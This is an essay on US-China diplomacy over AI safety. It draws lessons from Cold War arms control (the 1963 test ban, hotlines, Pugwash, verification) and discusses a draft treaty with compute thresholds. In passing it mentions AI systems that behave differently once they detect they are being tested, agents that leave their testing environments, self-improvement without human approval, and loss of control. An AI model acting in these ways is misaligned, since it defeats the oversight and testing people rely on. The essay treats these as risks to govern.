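A government can easily make a friendly speech without meaning it, so its rival has little reason to believe it. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed backing words with acts, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. As the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) describes it, one side takes a conciliatory step on its own, small and reversible enough to be safe but too plain for the other side to dismiss. It takes a bigger step if the rival responds with a comparable one, and can reverse the first step if the rival does nothing. A visible act also avoids reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it, since neither side has to accept the other's proposal. *Unilateral Initiatives* quotes an argument that the arms race grew this way, with each side responding to the other's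 last move without any agreement between them.

Kennedy's *American University Commencement* (1963) is the best-known attempt to put this into practice. In the speech, given on 10 June, he called communism "profoundly repugnant" but praised the Russian people for their science and courage, and recalled that at least 20 million of them had died in the Second World War. He quoted a Soviet book on military strategy that accused "American imperialist circles" of preparing for war, and called the accusation baseless. He then used the proverb that the wicked flee when no man pursues to warn Americans not to fall into "the same trap" and see only a distorted view of their rival. Dean Acheson had used the same proverb in 1949 to dismiss Soviet fears.

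He also announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The country gave up little by promising this, because neither superpower had held an atmospheric test since the end of 1962. Eight weeks later, the three foreign ministers signed the treaty.

Khrushchev called Kennedy's American University speech the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. But he said so to the American negotiator the day after the two sides had initialled the test ban treaty, when he had good reason to be gracious. The Cuban missile crisis had started the movement towards a treaty much earlier. In a letter to Kennedy during the crisis, reproduced by the University of Groningen, Khrushchev suggested that settling it could make a test ban easier. In December 1962 he wrote again and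 offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, welcomed the offer but insisted on eight to ten.

The talks stalled there, so fear of another crisis was not enough by itself to produce an agreement. Khrushchev had accepted an Anglo-American proposal of April 1963 to send envoys to Moscow before the speech, so the speech did not start the final negotiations either. According to the Arms Control Association, the decisive change came on 2 July, when he withdrew his offer of inspections but accepted a ban that left out underground tests and so did not require inspections. Washington had suggested such a ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962.

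Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, credit the speech and secret messages between the leaders with easing tensions. They also report that the American envoy, Averell Harriman, believed Khrushchev wanted the treaty as a way to isolate China, which was determined to test its own bomb. The speech probably helped with the timing of the treaty, but it explains little about the terms.

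In AI, companies have come closer to Osgood's scheme than governments have. Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators without waiting for his competitors, and Altman matched the promise the same day. Governments could do something similar. Before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as a list of Beijing's conditions. One condition was that Washington should first prove that its rules bind American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has largely met it, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. But the Trump administration keeps its framework for vetting new American models secret. Publishing the framework would be a visible first step and would do little harm to American security.

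The think tank also wants American laboratories to publish their research on alignment and control. It sees advantages in this even if China publishes nothing, because Chinese developers might use the research to make their models safer, which would make Americans safer too.

Unilateral steps are fragile, as the history of the test ban shows. The Soviet Union unilaterally stopped testing in March 1958, and the United States and Britain joined the moratorium that autumn. It lasted until September 1961, when Khrushchev resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The superpowers then tested more than 200 weapons in two years. Restraint is harder to verify in AI, because instruments abroad can detect a nuclear explosion but not a laboratory's decision to train its next model more slowly.

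### Contact between experts

Scientists can discuss ideas that would be risky for officials to raise, and their governments can disown those ideas if they go nowhere. The Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where they began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War for such discussions.

One Pugwash idea is unusually easy to trace. At a meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists discussed "black boxes", unmanned seismic stations that would record underground tremors and reduce the need for foreign inspectors. By December, Khrushchev was proposing three sites for them in his letters to Kennedy. He thought the idea was a British proposal that Washington had accepted, while Kennedy had heard that it was Soviet. Kennedy pointed out that the American scientists who signed the statement on black boxes spoke only for themselves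 and that none was a seismologist. He still thought the stations could be useful if they were in earthquake zones, and Khrushchev agreed to move two of them. The idea had reached both leaders within about three months of a private conference, but the two governments still disagreed about how many inspectors the Soviet Union would admit.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, describes a slower and larger success. He studied an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how a problem works and what to do about it. Around 1960, American strategists developed the theory that missile defences could make nuclear war more likely, because if one side could protect its cities, the other would build more missiles or fear a first strike. Many Soviet officials found this absurd. Premier Alexei Kosygin resisted the argument at a 1967 summit, but in 1972 his government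 signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

Adler argues that American policymakers adopted the theory first and that it then spread to the Soviet Union, where it shaped leaders' expectations of arms control. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories about one, as they do now with superintelligence. But Soviet leaders also had a material reason to sign, since a race in missile defence would have been expensive and the Americans might have won it. The experts Adler describes belonged to several factions that agreed on some points. That is encouraging for AI, where people who fear extinction and people who fear cyberattacks could support the same tests.

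Three current efforts resemble this work:

- **The International Dialogues on AI Safety** have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines, among them that AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The statement binds nobody, and its effect on policy is hard to trace.
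- **The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue** began in about 2019 and is for specialists in technology and national security. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that two foundations paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries. The participants agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **The International AI Safety Report** is a review of the evidence on advanced AI. Bengio chaired about 100 experts from more than 30 countries for the 2025 edition, according to Ashton–Hart in *Avoiding an AI race that nobody wins* (2025).

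Among these efforts, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is the most likely to have influenced governments, because Biden and Xi affirmed its position that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons in November 2024. The rule did not originate in the dialogue, and the United States had already adopted it as policy in 2022. But the meetings may have helped by showing each government that the other's experts could accept it.

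Tsinghua CISS, which runs the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue, suggests organising the official talks around the safety report's three kinds of risk: misuse, malfunction and harm to whole systems such as the economy. It would start with misuse by criminals and terrorists, where it sees the clearest chance of early cooperation. Bengio has also warned governments directly. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September 2026, he said that the companies building the most powerful systems had no convincing technical solutions to the dangers they admitted.

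Experts have influence only while politicians want to listen. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* examines American and Russian scientists who built cooperative nuclear programmes in the 1990s, many of which later faltered. Politicians can also suspect experts of serving a rival government. When the test ban talks were stuck, Khrushchev complained that the Western scientists who wanted inspections were government employees trying to bring in spies. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October 2026 that official talks on AI matter because they show that China's leaders have approved the subject. Private talks can prepare an agreement but cannot provide that approval.

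### Narrow technical agreements

Rivals can sometimes solve one practical problem without settling their larger dispute. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link, the original hotline. They used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when each needed to know what the other's forces were doing. The agreement did not require either side to trust the other's intentions or give up any weapons.

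The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is the closest equivalent for AI. Bessent wants either country to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to warrant an alert, or what would happen after one.

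These gaps matter more than they did for the hotline, because an official may not know what kind of event to report. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) asks how the two countries would tell whether an AI cyberattack across a border came from a malfunction, a criminal or a state. Common definitions would help. CCTV's other condition was that the two sides distinguish "a genuine security threat" from technological competition, and the Center for American Progress put that task on its own agenda for the September talks. Its five proposed results were:

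1. an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
2. a definition, narrow at first, of a threat serious enough to justify pacing
3. a working group on how each side uses tests and restrictions, with a date for its next meeting
4. a declaration that both sides should publish research on alignment and control
5. a statement by the two presidents about the risk of losing control of AI

The September summit produced a version of the first and set November for further talks. The published results did not include the others.

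Experts at a Brookings event in October wanted to build on this gradually, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Chan suggested "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents and facts already public. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie recommended technical exchanges on testing for loss of control, including when a system behaves differently once it detects that it is being tested. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines.

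The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would get better at building AI safely, with some help from the other, without needing identical rules. This avoids the hardest bargaining but does little to stop a race, since a developer can adopt every safety technique its rival shares and still be afraid to slow down.

Even companies from the same country find shared testing difficult. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot in which each tested the other's models. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in 2026 they nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models again. An exchange between an American and a Chinese laboratory would face the same commercial worries, as well as export law and concerns about spying.

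Red lines are more ambitious, because they forbid something. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), three civil-society groups urged governments on 24 September 2026 to limit recursive self-improvement. This followed a wider call for red lines at the United Nations a year earlier. AI already writes much of the leading laboratories' code, so anyone negotiating a ban on AI improving itself would have to decide how much human involvement makes the work acceptable.

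Narrow agreements can also fail when a government needs them. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a hotline call that the Chinese military did not connect. It also describes a 2015 promise by Xi and President Obama that neither government would support cyber theft of trade secrets with the intent of helping its own companies. The promise did not last, and neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". An AI agreement that forbids "deliberate" attacks would have the same flaw. A requirement to report any agent that leaves its testing environment, whatever the cause, would be easier to apply.

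Regular use could make a channel more reliable. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that the two countries get into the habit of talking before they need to. Officials who exchange reports of small incidents every month would at least know whom to call in a crisis.

### Verification

A binding AI slowdown would require verification, because each government would want to know that the other had really slowed. Negotiators of the nuclear test ban faced this problem from the start. In 1958 scientists from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground ones down to five. The remaining underground tests could look like earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors. Khrushchev refused, and admitted in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet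 Union was.

The treaty succeeded because the negotiators limited it to tests that each country could detect with its own instruments. Arguments about violations followed, as documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show, but the treaty survived them. The drawback was that underground testing became routine and the superpowers kept developing new weapons.

For AI, the most detailed recent plan for verification comes from MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presented a draft treaty at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing AI. The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations developers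 use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict. By the draft's own estimate, DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

These limits are enforceable because a leading model needs thousands of chips, which few companies can make. The coalition would track new chips from the factory, find existing ones through sales records, power use and intelligence, and send inspectors to the data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The cap is 16 because, by a rough calculation, that many chips would need about four years to reach the upper threshold, though only about two weeks to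 reach the lower one. This assumes that a training run achieves half of an H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then reach it without being monitored. The draft therefore also bans some research, which is its most intrusive provision and probably the hardest to enforce.

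Current and proposed checks differ greatly in what they can establish:

| Object of the check | What it can establish | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Where manufacturers send them | Later smuggling |
| Data centres | The location of large sites | Small or hidden clusters |
| Use of chips | Whether they are training a new model, given physical access | Much more, if inspectors must work remotely |
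| Company safety practices | Whether staff keep the company's promises, given outside evaluators with good access | Projects the company conceals |
| Finished models | How they behave in tests | How they behave elsewhere |
| Research | What known specialists are working on, from interviews and whistleblowers | Ideas that a small group keeps secret |

The outside evaluators now entering American companies could help with the fourth row, but they were not set up to reassure the Chinese government. Chinese officials would want some say in who the evaluators are and what they may report.

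Inspections could also leak valuable knowledge, because an inspector who can tell exactly what a chip is doing might learn how a rival trains its models. Scher and colleagues concede this, and also that their plan would give up the American lead. Kennedy faced a similar objection to inspections in 1962 and offered to accept any reasonable security precautions while inspectors travelled to a site, provided the inspectors could confirm where they were. Engineers might build tamper-resistant devices into AI chips to show what type of work a chip is doing without revealing the model, but these devices are at an early stage.

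Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. Their plan has one diplomatic advantage over Amodei's. China would help run the agreement from the beginning, and export controls would mainly target countries outside it. This would greatly weaken Xiang Ligang's complaint that China was being asked to slow down while its rival held it back.

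A less ambitious treaty could copy the 1963 test ban and cover only what outsiders can already detect, such as the construction of the largest data centres. It would probably be easier to sign, but developers could respond as the nuclear powers did and put more effort into what the treaty allowed, in this case better algorithms and smaller sites.

### Talks as a cover for delay

Some critics object to the talks themselves, fearing that a rival will negotiate in bad faith or that endless meetings will replace rules. A Project Syndicate account of the first official US-China AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, concluded that both sides were paying lip service to dialogue. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to export controls. Before the talks, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* had warned against creating another forum for the "ritual airing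 of grievances".

The two delegations also differed in expertise. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra, then at the White House, and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. Discussing how to test a model requires technical expertise on both sides.

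The Center for American Progress replies that talks require mutual self-interest rather than trust. A runaway AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably worries more about an American model than a Chinese one. Beijing would then have a selfish reason to learn what Washington is doing about the danger. This is plausible, though still an outsider's guess about what Chinese leaders think.

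Talks carry little risk as long as neither side has to slow down first. The more serious danger is that they take too long. The test ban came almost five years after negotiations opened in Geneva, and Amodei thinks a dangerous swarm of agents could appear within a year. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) expects doubts about intent, access, verification and security to trouble the new dialogue from the start. Observers could judge its progress by signs such as whether the two governments name the people who staff the incident channel and agree on what counts as an incident.

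### Advice for people who write and speak about AI

Journalists, researchers and executives can avoid making a treaty harder to reach, even though they cannot negotiate one. The following habits make writing about AI more accurate, though no experiment has shown that they change policy. There is some evidence that the opposite habits cause trouble.

Writers should name the person or body that acted instead of the nation. "China rejected the slowdown" describes September 2026 poorly, because the commerce ministry attacked one executive's plan and the government agreed to hold talks on AI risk less than two weeks later. The ministry made the same mistake when it treated Amodei's essay as White House policy. Kennedy carefully distinguished the Soviet system, which he condemned, from the Russian people, whom he praised in the same passage.

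The term "AI race" needs explaining because people use it to mean different things. Biden's officials and Trump's both wanted to beat China, but they meant different things by it and adopted different policies on chips. The Center for American Progress describes "dual AI races", one between the two countries and one among the companies within each. An agreement with Beijing would not end the pressure on American laboratories, because their closest competitors are in the same city.

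Claims about a rival's aims should rest on the rival's own documents, with their dates. An American who says that Beijing is racing to superintelligence should be able to point to a plan that states that goal, and the AI+ Initiative does not. A writer can quote a document without believing it, as Kennedy did with the Soviet book on strategy. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams used this method for the first six terms in their glossary, which included "autonomous weapons systems". They set each government's published definitions side by side and did not try to negotiate a common one.

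Writers and pollsters should also make clear that in a joint slowdown both countries would slow down, and state what each would have to do and how the other would check. Politicians who feel they must sound tough would do better to promise that their country will lead than to rule out a particular concession. Weiss and Dafoe found that bluster hurt leaders less than failing to carry out an explicit threat.
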